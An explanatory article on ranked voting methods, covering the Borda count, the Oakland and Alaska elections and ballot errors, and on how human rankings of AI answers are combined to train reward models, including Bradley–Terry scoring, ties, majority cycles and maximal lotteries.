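Sharing the points fits the usual assumption that unranked candidates are tied for last, and it means every ballot contributes the same total. Giving nothing for blanks makes voters more tempted to leave candidates unranked. If A's five supporters had ranked B second, B would have won by 13 to 10, but by leaving B off they elect A. Sharing reduces that temptation but doesn't remove it, because B still gets half a point from each short ballot instead of a full one. However, a majority of these nine voters put A first, and the rule that gives nothing for blanks is the one that elects A.

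Begich wins the Borda count in the Alaskan election whichever way blanks are scored. He beats Peltola by 189,076 points to 170,717 if unranked candidates get no points, and by 211,585.5 to 186,998 if they share the remaining points.

### The wrong winner in Oakland

In November 2022, voters in Oakland, California, chose a school director for the city's District 4. Alameda County, which ran the election, certified Nick Resnick as the winner, but the real winner was Mike Hutchinson, whom the county had placed third.

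The mistake was in one setting of the counting software. If a voter leaves the first line blank or writes in an ineligible name there, Oakland's rules move the voter's next choice up immediately. The software instead set such ballots aside for the first round and brought them back only after eliminating a candidate. The Alameda County Registrar of Voters' *Ranked-Choice Voting Tally* puts the number of suspended ballots at 235. McCune gives these totals for the three official candidates:

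| | With the wrong setting | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Resnick | 9,954 | 10,015 |
| Manigo | 8,153 | 8,190 |
| Hutchinson | 8,112 | 8,227 |
| Eliminated first | Hutchinson | Manigo |
| Final round | Resnick 12,352, Manigo 11,753 | Hutchinson 12,421, Resnick 12,165 |

Accounts differ slightly on how far the faulty count put Hutchinson behind Pecolia Manigo. FairVote, quoted on the Election Law Blog, gives the margin as 29 votes rather than 41. The accounts agree that Hutchinson should have been 37 votes ahead.

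By the final round the software had restored the missing ballots, so its totals for Resnick against Manigo were correct, but they were the wrong pair to compare. The choice of pair mattered because the three candidates formed a majority cycle, so the winner depended on who was eliminated first. Hutchinson beat Resnick, Resnick beat Manigo, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 11,370 to 11,322.

FairVote and another group that supports ranked voting found the error by examining the ballot record. According to Ballotpedia's *Oakland Unified School District, California, elections (2022)*, the county admitted the error on 28 December, but Resnick still took office on 9 January 2023. He resigned in February, and on 6 March a judge declared Hutchinson the winner. McCune knows of no earlier case in which a processing error gave an American ranked election to the wrong person.

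This was a plain mistake, not a defensible reading of unclear ballots. McCune recounted the election under the rules that various American offices use for skipped ranks and overvotes, and Hutchinson won every time. The Borda count is another matter, because about 30% of the voters ranked only one of the three:

| Rule for unranked candidates | Hutchinson | Manigo | Resnick |
|---|---|---|---|
| No points | 23,743 | 23,123 | 24,517 |
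| Equal shares of the remaining points | 26,536 | 26,156.5 | 26,603.5 |
| Full points for the next place | 29,329 | 29,190 | 28,690 |

McCune reports the first and third rows, and the middle row can be calculated from the same schedule. Resnick wins under the first two rules and finishes last under the third. The result also depends on which alternatives are listed. Voters could also rank two write-ins, and if those stay on the list, first place is worth four points instead of two and Hutchinson wins under both of the rules that McCune tried.

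### How often voters mismark ballots

The political scientists Stephen Pettigrew and Dylan Radley found that nearly 1 in 20 voters in a typical ranked race marked the ballot improperly. But only 0.35% of ballots were rejected in the first round and 0.53% by the last, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Study: 1 in 20 voters make ballot mistakes with ranked choice voting*. Most mismarked ballots therefore still count, as a ballot with a repeated first choice normally does.

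Penn Today's *Ranked ‘avoid’* summarises the same research by saying that an improper mark is nearly ten times as likely to invalidate someone's vote in a ranked race as in other races. The ratio is large, but the rates are small, with about 1 in 190 ballots rejected even by the final round. Some increase is also unavoidable. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Deficiencies in Recent Research on Ranked Choice Voting Ballot Error Rates* points out that voters can go wrong on a single-choice ballot only by leaving it blank, marking too many names or filling in an oval badly. On a ranked ballot, they can also skip or repeat a rank.

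Small error rates still matter if some groups make more errors than others. In New York City's first ranked primaries, in 2021, overvotes spoiled a larger share of ballots in districts with lower incomes and less education, according to *More Chances, Fewer Problems*. Discarding every doubtful ballot would remove more voters from some neighbourhoods than from others, so the schedule would misrepresent the electorate even if each decision looked neutral.

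Some apparent errors may come from the scanner. *Random errors are not necessarily politically neutral* (2020) examined repeated and missing numbers on Tasmanian ballots from Australia's 2016 Senate election. The pattern was consistent with an error in roughly 0.5% of digits, but the data can't show whether voters wrote the wrong numbers or the scanner misread correct ones. Officials would have to compare a sample of the paper ballots with the electronic record to find out.

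### How much the lower ranks matter

Many schedules come from ballots that limit how many candidates a voter can rank, so lower preferences are missing. Dickerson, Martin and McCune (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation*, measured how often such a limit would change an instant-runoff winner. They took 1,171 elections in which voters could rank every candidate, deleted all rankings below a chosen position and recounted the ballots. Each row includes only elections with at least two more candidates than the limit, because a voter who ranks all but one candidate has already placed the other one last.

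| Ranks kept | Elections | Same winner as with all ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,171 | 76.1% |
| 2 | 1,139 | 89.7% |
| 3 | 1,073 | 96.8% |
| 4 | 926 | 98.9% |
| 5 | 708 | 99.7% |
| 6 | 418 | 100% |

The first row is plurality, whose winner matched the instant-runoff winner about three times in four. The effect of a limit isn't always gradual. In an 11-candidate council election in North Ayrshire, Scotland, the same candidate won under every limit except a limit of nine.

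These figures probably overstate how often a limit matters in ordinary elections. Dickerson and colleagues left out contests that someone won in the first round, where no limit could make a difference. Most of their data came from Scottish council elections that fill several seats, and these tend to be close when counted as if they filled only one. But they also assume that voters given fewer lines would fill them in the same way. A voter with only three lines might leave out a hopeless favourite to make room for a likely finalist, and recounting existing ballots can't measure that.

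### Testing the result

A simple test of whether doubtful ballots matter is to compare their number with the margins. In Alaska, 3,707 ballots dropped out before the three-way count. If all of them had gone to Begich, he would still have finished behind Palin and been eliminated first. If all had gone to Palin, Peltola would still have won the final round by more than 1,500 votes. If all had favoured Peltola over Begich, he would still have beaten her head to head. The doubtful ballots therefore don't affect who won or who the Condorcet winner was, so there is no need to settle what each one meant.

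If the margin is smaller than the number of doubtful ballots, the next test is to recount under each reasonable set of rules. In a 2021 city council election in Portland, Maine, the software reported a final-round tie, with 8,529 votes each for Brandon Mazer and Roberto Rodriguez. Portland discards an overvote and everything below it. McCune recounted the ballots by the Minneapolis method, which skips the overvote and moves to the next ranking, and Mazer won by 8,552 to 8,539. Mazer also won under every other reasonable treatment of skips and overvotes that McCune considered. In the end, a hand recount put Rodriguez ahead by a few votes, and Mazer gave up a legal challenge over the ballots still in dispute.

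Choosing a rule for those ballots at that point would have meant choosing the winner. The rules therefore have to be in place before the election and be precise enough to cover a ballot like the one with three marks for Begich. *The Instant Runoff Voting Patchwork* (2025), a law review article, recommends rules that keep as many ballots as possible in the final round. By that standard, a ballot with A first, two blank lines and then B should pass to B once A is eliminated, which is right only if the voter didn't put B at the bottom to show dislike. If an election office publishes the original marks alongside its rules, others can at least see how many such ballots there were and whether they affected the result.

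## Collecting rankings of AI outputs from people

Companies that train AI models also ask people, often paid contractors, to rank answers to the same prompt, such as two replies to a medical question. They use these rankings to train a reward model rather than to elect a winning answer. The reward model learns to give any answer a numerical score, and the company then trains the AI model to produce answers that score highly. Because annotators provide an order but the training requires numbers, the company needs a method for converting rankings into scores.

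### From video clips to chatbots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method to train AI systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and took three to five seconds to pick the one that better fitted a short description of the task. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would be hard to specify in a formula. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found comparisons easier in some tasks, and they were just as useful for learning what people wanted. This practical reason was separate from Robbins's and Arrow's doubts about adding up satisfaction.

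To get scores from choices, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that works much like chess ratings. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two alternatives, then

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer that leads by 1 has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 3 has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible. Under this model, an answer that people choose more reliably therefore counts as better by a larger amount, although no annotator has said how much better it is.

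In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and called the result InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors and collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, and the researchers split the ranking into pairs, which gave 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine.

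Ranking nine answers saves work because 19 well-chosen comparisons are always enough to order them. But the remaining pairs follow from transitivity, so they are not separate judgements and can't reveal a cycle. One misplaced answer can also put up to eight pairs in the wrong order. Still, the method worked well. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to the largest GPT-3 model's about 85% of the time.

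### What companies collect now

Companies can often check answers in mathematics or programming automatically, so they need human preferences mainly where no answer is simply correct. Lambert said in the 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that almost everyone trains on pairs of one chosen and one rejected answer, and keeps any ratings separately. Outsiders can rarely check the details, because few developers publish both their human data and the method they used to collect it.

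Annotators are often asked how much better one answer is, as well as which one they prefer. Some forms use a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. The scale used for an early version of Anthropic's Claude had eight points and no midpoint, so annotators had to favour one answer. Other forms use grades such as "significantly better" and "slightly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to train on these grades, and *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes what Meta did with them for its Llama 3 models.

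| Grade | Extra lead in score (tested for Llama 2) | Treated as a probability | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 95% | Kept as a win |
| Better | 2 | 85% | Kept as a win |
| Slightly better | 1 | 75% | Discarded |
| Negligibly or marginally better | 0 | 65% | Discarded |

Researchers chose the numbers in the middle columns by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues instead had the reward model learn from the data how large a score lead each grade represents. On new comparisons, their method predicted the annotator's grade to within one step about 85% of the time. It still uses the same boundaries between grades for every annotator, which assumes that they all mean the same thing by "slightly better".

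Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators what the grades mean. "Slightly better", for example, would mean that 75% of people think the answer is better. This gives annotators the same standard, but it also changes the question from how much better an answer is to how many people would prefer it. For example, nearly everyone prefers an answer with a spelling mistake corrected, even though the correction improves it only slightly.

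Finer grades can help if annotators use them consistently. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, replacing a plain choice with five levels raised one reward model's accuracy on unfamiliar data from 76.7% to 81.0% and another's from 82.4% to 85.8%. But a single AI model supplied the judgements behind all the labels, so the simulation did not include annotators who used the grades differently.

### Do comparisons avoid scoring bias?

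Numerical scores are distorted by leniency, where an annotator scores everything high, and by stretch, where an annotator spreads scores widely. A plain choice between two answers leaves no room for either, but stretch returns when annotators also grade how much better the chosen answer is. If one annotator calls most differences "significant" and another calls the same differences "slight", the first has more influence on a reward model trained with Llama 2's margins. Leniency still cancels out, because each grade describes a difference between two answers.

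Even without grades, the format may change what annotators pay attention to. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people judge 500 pairs of answers from a small language model. Thirteen annotators scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Another thirteen compared the answers in pairs, choosing the better one or "equal". The researchers combined three annotators' judgements in each format and checked whether the higher-scoring answer was also the one people chose.

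| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: answer 1 | Comparison: answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scores: equal** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| **Scores: answer 1** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Scores: answer 2** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The formats disagreed on 59.4% of the pairs. In most of these cases, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. They favoured opposite answers in 14.2% of all pairs, which is about a third of the pairs in which both produced a winner.

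Some of this disagreement arose because different people used each format, and annotators disagreed with one another even when they all made comparisons. Bansal and colleagues checked one annotator's choices against the combined choice of three others, giving half a point if only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. By the same scoring, agreement between the two formats in the table is about 63%. The figures aren't fully comparable, since three people's combined judgement should be steadier than one person's, but they suggest that much of the 60% disagreement would have appeared without any change of format.

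The researchers also had the AI model GPT-3.5 judge in both formats, so differences between people could not explain any disagreement. Its scores and choices conflicted on 58% of about 42,000 pairs, partly because the researchers recorded "equal" whenever its choice changed with the order of the answers. In another test, scores for two answers shown side by side disagreed with scores given separately on 58% of pairs. Both sets of scores ran from 1 to 7, so seeing the answers together may matter at least as much as switching from numbers to choices.

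Annotators' explanations give some idea of what changes when people compare answers instead of scoring them. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question under strict rules about length and wording, and both answers broke the rules. Two of the three people who compared them preferred the second, and one explained that it "manages to make a riddle out of it" while the first was boring. Three other people scored the first answer 4, 4 and 5, and three scored the second 2, 1 and 2, mostly because of the rules it broke. The people who compared noticed what made one answer more interesting, while those who scored checked each answer against the instructions. But the paper's summary reports almost the opposite pattern, in which annotators gave denser answers higher scores and favoured accuracy when comparing. A few examples can't establish which qualities each format favours.

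The feedback format also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers to each new prompt. They measured how often the chosen answers beat those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows the improvement in this win rate over the original language model, in percentage points.

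| | Trained on scores | Trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| People compared the answers | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| People scored the answers | 5.0 | 4.3 |

Training on comparisons looks far better in the first row and slightly worse in the second. A company that uses comparisons for both training and testing may therefore overestimate its progress.

### Style and AI judges

Developers now use AI models for much of the judging that people used to do. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how easily style misleads these models. They recorded which of two answers each of four open models preferred. They then had another AI model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, instructing it not to change any factual claims, even wrong ones.

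The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they compared the two answers directly, but their verdict changed in only 9% when they scored each answer separately. The three kinds of rewriting were about equally effective.

The researchers tested whether scores changed less simply because they were insensitive to any difference, using prompts with formatting rules that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. When both answers followed every rule, separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, while direct comparisons tied in only 2% to 7%, although the judges could call a tie. When one answer broke a rule but sounded more assertive, the better answer still usually got the higher separate score, but direct comparisons became much less accurate. The separate scores therefore did respond to quality, at least of this simple kind.

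A ranking of four to nine answers could depend partly on which answers are in the set. Tripathi and colleagues asked two models to judge three answers, then replaced one answer. The models reversed their order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the model and the position of the replaced answer.

These experiments had no human judges, and much stronger AI models now exist. People may be less easily impressed than AI judges by some kinds of style. In Bansal and colleagues' human comparisons, for example, the preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. Even so, the results show that comparisons can remove scoring bias but introduce another bias by turning a trivial difference into a win.

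### Trade-offs between prompts

A reward model also has to weigh improvements on one prompt against improvements on another. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, while model B improves the style of two other answers. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but most people would prefer model A. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method can always choose correctly in such cases if its only data are choices between answers to the same prompt.

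The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose two people agree that the first model gives the better answer to prompt 1 and the second gives the better answer to prompt 2. One person cares more about prompt 1 and so prefers the first model, while the other cares more about prompt 2 and so prefers the second. Their comparisons are identical, so any training method has to pick the same model for both, and it will be wrong for one of them however many comparisons of this kind they make.

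The Bradley–Terry model uses how reliably people choose an improved answer to estimate the size of the improvement. But people would avoid a spelling mistake about as reliably as they would avoid dangerous medical advice, so the model would treat the two corrections as equally large improvements. Most datasets also contain only one judgement per pair, so nobody can observe how reliably people would choose each answer.

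Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one AI answer with another. They collected more than 25,000 of these amounts. Annotators said that naming an amount took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing an answer. The researchers divided each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation so that naming larger sums would not give anyone more influence.

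One of their tests used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so annotators could say which model they preferred overall. The researchers then compared direct preference optimization, a common training method that learns from choices without a separate reward model, with a version that used the amounts. They counted a method as correct if it leaned towards a model that the annotator liked at least as much as the other.

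| | All 401 cases | 48 cases where the methods disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on choices | 83.3% | 33.3% |
| Trained on amounts | 90.3% | 91.7% |

In the 48 disagreements, the amounts were right 44 times and the choices 16 times. These counts add up to 60, so both must have been right in 12 cases, which is possible only if the annotator was indifferent between the models. Excluding those ties, the amounts were right 32 times and the choices 4 times.

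The benefit was less clear with full training on a chatbot. Both methods favoured the preferred answer in about 51% of new comparisons. Training on amounts did better when the researchers weighted each comparison by the amount annotators would pay (56.7% to 52.8%), but worse on matters of style (55.6% to 66.7%). One would expect this trade-off from a method that concentrates on what people say is important.

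Annotators could say which of two improvements matters more, such as correcting the medical answer or polishing the two others, so the theorem doesn't show that they have to give numbers. These judgements are still ordinal, but they compare improvements across prompts, and ordinary datasets never include such comparisons.

Whitfill and Slocum also assume that there is only one preference to satisfy, the developer's, so they don't have to decide how to combine different people's preferences. For a group, dividing by the standard deviation would have the same drawback as rescaling scores, because it would also remove real differences in how much people care.

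### What a forced choice hides

Christiano and colleagues let annotators say that two clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them. They counted a tie as half a choice for each clip and left pairs that annotators couldn't compare out of the data. Many later forms don't distinguish between these answers. The eight-point scale allows neither, and the middle grade that Afsharrad and colleagues describe covers both "approximately equal" and "unsure".

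Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly what researchers lose by forcing a choice. They assume that each annotator answers anonymously and that people with no preference pick either answer with equal probability. Suppose half the annotators choose A and half choose B. This result has at least three possible explanations:

| Explanation | Two people disagree | One person gives two different answers | People say "no preference" if allowed |
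|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference changes at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody prefers either answer | 50% | 50% | 100% |

When people are forced to choose between AI outputs, their answers look the same whether they disagree because of noise, different preferences, or an unclear question. Asking the same person again identifies different preferences, and allowing people to abstain identifies an unclear question. A developer might collect more answers to average out noise, train different versions for users with different preferences, or rewrite an unclear question.

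The same problem occurs when one answer has a clear lead. If 70% choose A, as many as 60% of the annotators could have no preference. The other 40% would all prefer A, and half of the 60% would pick A by chance.

Forced choices reveal only the net preference, which is the share of people who prefer A minus the share who prefer B. Repeated questions also reveal lasting disagreement, measured as

2 × (how often two people disagree − how often one person gives two different answers).

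This quantity is 0 if everyone has the same tendencies and 1 if two equal camps never change their minds. Abstentions show the share of answers that express no preference. Researchers need both repeats and abstentions to recover all three quantities, but they can limit both to a small sample of prompts.

Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on artificial data, and real annotators may not behave as it assumes. An annotator who remembers an earlier choice and repeats it will seem more certain than they are. If people with no preference tend to pick the first answer on the screen, forced choices won't measure even the net preference correctly.

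Researchers can't tell from an abstention whether someone found the answers equal, found them incomparable or refused to judge. To distinguish indifference from incomparability, they could correct a small mistake in one of the answers and ask again. Someone who had found the answers equal would now prefer the corrected one, while someone who had found them incomparable might still prefer neither.

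AI judges don't always use an abstain option well. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave AI models incomplete preference lists and asked questions that couldn't be answered from them. The models often filled the gaps with their own assumptions. In one test, adding the option "not enough information" helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise unanswerable questions, but made Claude 4.5 Sonnet choose that option even when the list contained the answer.

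### Training with ties

The basic training method requires a winner in every pair, so researchers often discard ties. Bansal and colleagues removed the comparisons that GPT-3.5 had marked "equal", nearly half of the total. Liu and colleagues instead counted each tie as half a win for both answers. The reward model fits such a label best by giving the two answers the same score, so it can learn from ties which differences don't matter.

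They tested this with two small reward models, based on Llama and Gemma, always using 32,768 pairs in total. The table shows how often each model identified the better answer in data similar to its training data and in data from other sources.

| Share of ties | Llama, similar data | Llama, other data | Gemma, similar data | Gemma, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
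| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

Replacing some clear preferences with ties slightly improved accuracy on data similar to the training data. On other data the results were mixed, and many of the differences are no larger than the variation between training runs. Training only on ties failed, because a reward model can fit them perfectly by giving every answer the same score. The experiment kept the total amount of data fixed, but a project that discards ties ends up with less data, so the practical case for keeping them is stronger than the table indicates.

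The ties came from a larger reward model that scored the two answers nearly equal. A human annotator might also press "equal" because they are tired or the answers are hard to compare. Counting incomparable answers as ties can mislead a reward model trained on the data. If an annotator can't compare a cautious answer with either of two versions of a creative one, the two ties imply that both versions deserve the same score, even if one is clearly better. A form with separate buttons for "equal" and "can't compare", as Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, avoids this, as long as the researchers also report how many pairs they left out.

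## Combining human rankings to train AI systems

In the vacation club's election, ten people each compared all three destinations, and one of the three had to win. By contrast, each annotator who gives feedback on an AI system sees only a few answers to a few prompts, and most pairs of answers get only one judgement. Most of the answers that the reward model will later score don't exist yet. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the reward model has to generalise to new answers, new prompts and people who gave no feedback.

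The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), pools all the comparisons as if annotators were interchangeable. If two annotators disagree about a pair, it treats the disagreement as noise around a single shared opinion.

### How a reward model counts votes

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). If everyone had the same tastes and chose with a little noise, fitting this formula would recover the shared scores. If their tastes differ, the fitted scores are a compromise, and under ideal conditions they rank the answers in the same order as the Borda count.

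To see why, suppose we know what share of people prefer each answer in every pair, every pair counts equally, and the model can give any answer any score. Training raises an answer's score if the answer wins more often than the formula predicts, and lowers it if the answer wins less often. The scores settle when, for every answer A,

sum of σ(r(A) − r(z)) over the other answers z = sum of the shares who prefer A to z.

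The right-hand side is A's Borda score divided by the number of people. The left-hand side is larger for answers with higher scores, because σ increases with the difference between scores. Counting each answer as half a win against itself makes the sums for different answers cover the same opponents. The scores must therefore put the answers in the same order as the Borda scores do.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red, green, blue, and three rank blue, red, green. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, although a majority puts blue first. Fitting the formula to these preferences gives scores of about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green, which imply the following shares:

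| | Actual share | Share implied by the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

Each colour's total is right. Red, for example, has 140% in both columns. But the model wrongly predicts that most people prefer red to blue. Without green, blue would have scored higher than red.

One can defend red as a compromise, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last. This is the old dispute between Borda and Condorcet, except that here the rule follows from a formula that developers adopted for statistical reasons. They also inherit the rule's sensitivity to near-copies, which matters because AI models easily produce many wordings of the same answer.

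The next stage of training can turn a small lead into a large one. In an idealised version of this stage, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(k × r), where k is the strength of the training. If red and blue start equally likely, red becomes about 1.4 times as likely as blue with k = 1, and about 21 times as likely with k = 10.

### One judgement per pair

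*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) partly defends the standard method. If each pair is judged only once, every recorded result is a win or a loss with no margin. An answer that wins all its comparisons then gets the highest score, so the reward model finds the Condorcet winner if there is one.

However, this is the Condorcet winner among the recorded judgements, which may not be the population's. Suppose a different random member of a large group, with the same mix of preferences as the five people, judges each pair of colours. Red always beats green and has a 40% chance of beating blue, so it wins both its comparisons 40% of the time. Blue wins both of its own only 36% of the time, and the three judgements form a cycle in the remaining 24% of cases.

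Xiao and colleagues also suggest asking several people about each pair and training only on the majority's choice. Blue would then win in the colour example. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers already do something like this. The drawback is that a 51% majority counts the same as a unanimous vote.

### Why linked comparisons help

Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but someone who wants to avoid leaving people badly served would choose the first answer. If each person compares the two answers once and must pick one, the result is an even split, which could also mean that nobody has a preference.

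Two comparisons per person can distinguish these cases, even without repeating a question. Suppose each person compares two pairs of answers, and each pair has one formal and one casual answer. In the first population below, nobody cares about formality. In the second, half the people always prefer the formal answer and half always prefer the casual one.

| Choices in the two pairs | Nobody cares | Two opposed camps |
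|---|---|---|
| Formal, formal | 25% | 50% |
| Formal, casual | 25% | 0% |
| Casual, formal | 25% | 0% |
| Casual, casual | 25% | 50% |

In both populations, people split evenly on each pair taken separately. We can tell the populations apart only if we know which two choices came from the same person, and only if people's tastes carry over from one pair to the next. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that, under conditions like these, two comparisons per person are enough to determine how tastes are distributed across a population.

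Asking people to choose the best of three answers can also help show how their opinions of the answers are connected. Suppose A1 and A2 are similar, B is different, and people split evenly between any two of them. If people's opinions of the three answers are unrelated, each should be the favourite of about a third of them. But if anyone who likes A1 also likes A2, B will be the favourite of about half, and A1 and A2 of about a quarter each. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that best-of-three choices are enough to identify these connections almost completely, again under certain conditions.

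These results are the best reason to collect longer rankings. A ranking of four answers links all its comparisons to the same person and gives that person's favourite among any three. But training on separate pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, doesn't use those links. Longer rankings help with disagreement only if developers record who made each ranking and use a method that takes this into account.

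### How much welfare can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much worse off users can be because this information is missing. They assume that each user values each answer between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability σ(β × (u(x) − u(y))). β measures how reliably people choose what they value more. With β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

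Suppose 10% of users value A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 90% value B at 0.044 and A at 0. The 10% nearly always choose A, and the others choose B about 55% of the time. Overall the comparisons split evenly, although A is worth an average of about 0.10 per user and B about 0.04. With only two answers, a method could limit the loss by choosing at random. But if there are many answers like B and one like A, and every pair splits evenly, choosing at random will almost always miss A.

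In the worst case, the best possible average value is at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

times what any method can achieve from one comparison per user. That is 2.5 times for β = 5 and 5 times for β = 10. This limit doesn't grow with the number of answers, as it does when people always choose what they prefer. Noise helps here because people with strong preferences choose more consistently than people who hardly care, so the totals contain some information about intensity.

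For large β, RLHF's worst case is at least twice as bad as this limit. When developers keep the trained model close to the original, as they usually do, the loss can grow exponentially with β, and it has no limit if the two answers in each pair aren't chosen independently. Asking each user for more comparisons doesn't lower the β/2 limit for RLHF, because RLHF doesn't use the connections between a user's comparisons.

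These are worst cases and don't measure how much welfare is lost with an actual chatbot. A 2026 follow-up by Oko and colleagues is subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

Even complete rankings can fail to identify a model's best strategy for answering questions. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) assumes unlimited, error-free comparisons and no disagreement between people. It treats each question as a voter and each of the model's strategies as a candidate. A strategy that double-checks its work may never give the best answer to any single question, because a more direct answer reads better when it happens to be right. But it may still be the best strategy overall if the direct ones sometimes fail badly. Comparisons don't show how bad those failures are, and the paper proves that the resulting loss can grow with the square root of the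 number of strategies.

### Majority cycles in theory and in data

A reward model gives each answer a numerical score, so its rankings can't contain a cycle. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) describe a majority cycle of three answers in which two-thirds of people hold each preference. To match these shares, the model would have to score the preferred answer in each pair about 0.69 higher than the other. Those three differences would add up to 2.08, but score differences around a cycle must add up to zero. The model fits the preferences best by giving all three answers the same score.

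A cruder model may miss the cycle because it treats some different answers as the same. Dong and colleagues show that a more detailed representation of the answers preserves more of people's preferences but can also expose more cycles. In their experiments, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if no pair of answers is tied, the answers can be scored to match every majority preference if and only if there is no majority cycle. They also prove that with at least three annotators, the chance of a cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. This holds if every ranking is equally likely, and also if some answers tend to rank higher than others, provided the differences in their appeal stay within fixed limits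 and annotators rank independently.

*TASTE*, a dataset by Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), can be used to compare real preferences with random rankings. Ten professional designers worked in two groups of five. Each compared four AI-generated images per prompt, with 80 prompts for each of nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. If a group had ranked the images at random, 21.1% of prompts would have produced a majority cycle. The actual rates for the nine criteria ranged from 6.2% to 15.0%, and four were significantly below the random rate. Overall, about 84 of 720 prompts had a cycle, compared with 152 expected by chance.

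Zhu and colleagues also calculated rates for other data, using four items and five people each time:

| Data | Prompts or samples with a majority cycle |
|---|---|
| Photo-style AI images | 6.0% |
| Sushi | 10.7% |
| Films | 14.6% |
| Random rankings | 21.1% |

These figures are consistent with the theorem, which is about long lists of answers. Four images form only four sets of three, while ten form 120. At least 2.9% of the sets of three in *TASTE* were cyclic. At that rate, a prompt with ten images would have an average of at least 3.5 cyclic sets. The rate could differ for ten answers from one model, which might be more alike than these images from four different systems.

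The researchers conclude that the designers share a weak common ordering and don't belong to rival camps. The low cycle rates are poor evidence against camps, because two camps with different rankings can exist without producing a cycle. In the colour example, the five people form two camps, and the majority ranking is that of the larger camp.

A cycle may also do little harm if it doesn't involve the best answers. For example, one answer can beat all the others even when three of them form a cycle.

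### Choosing answers by lottery

An election usually has to produce one winner, but a chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt, so human rankings can be used to set the probability of each answer. Maximal lotteries, which Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965, are one way to choose these probabilities. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the alternatives so that no single alternative or other lottery would beat it on average in pairwise votes.

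If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, so blue wins in the colour example. In a cycle of three, each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. For example, the seven members of the vacation club who vote when Ann, Eve and Jim are away prefer Anaheim to Orlando by one vote, Orlando to Hawaii by one vote, and Hawaii to Anaheim by five. The lottery therefore gives Orlando a 5/7 chance and Anaheim and Hawaii 1/7 each. Orlando loses to Anaheim by one vote and Hawaii beats Anaheim by five, so with these probabilities the lottery's average margin against Anaheim is zero.

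Hawaii has the most Borda points and its only defeat is by one vote, but its large margin is against Anaheim, which the lottery seldom picks.

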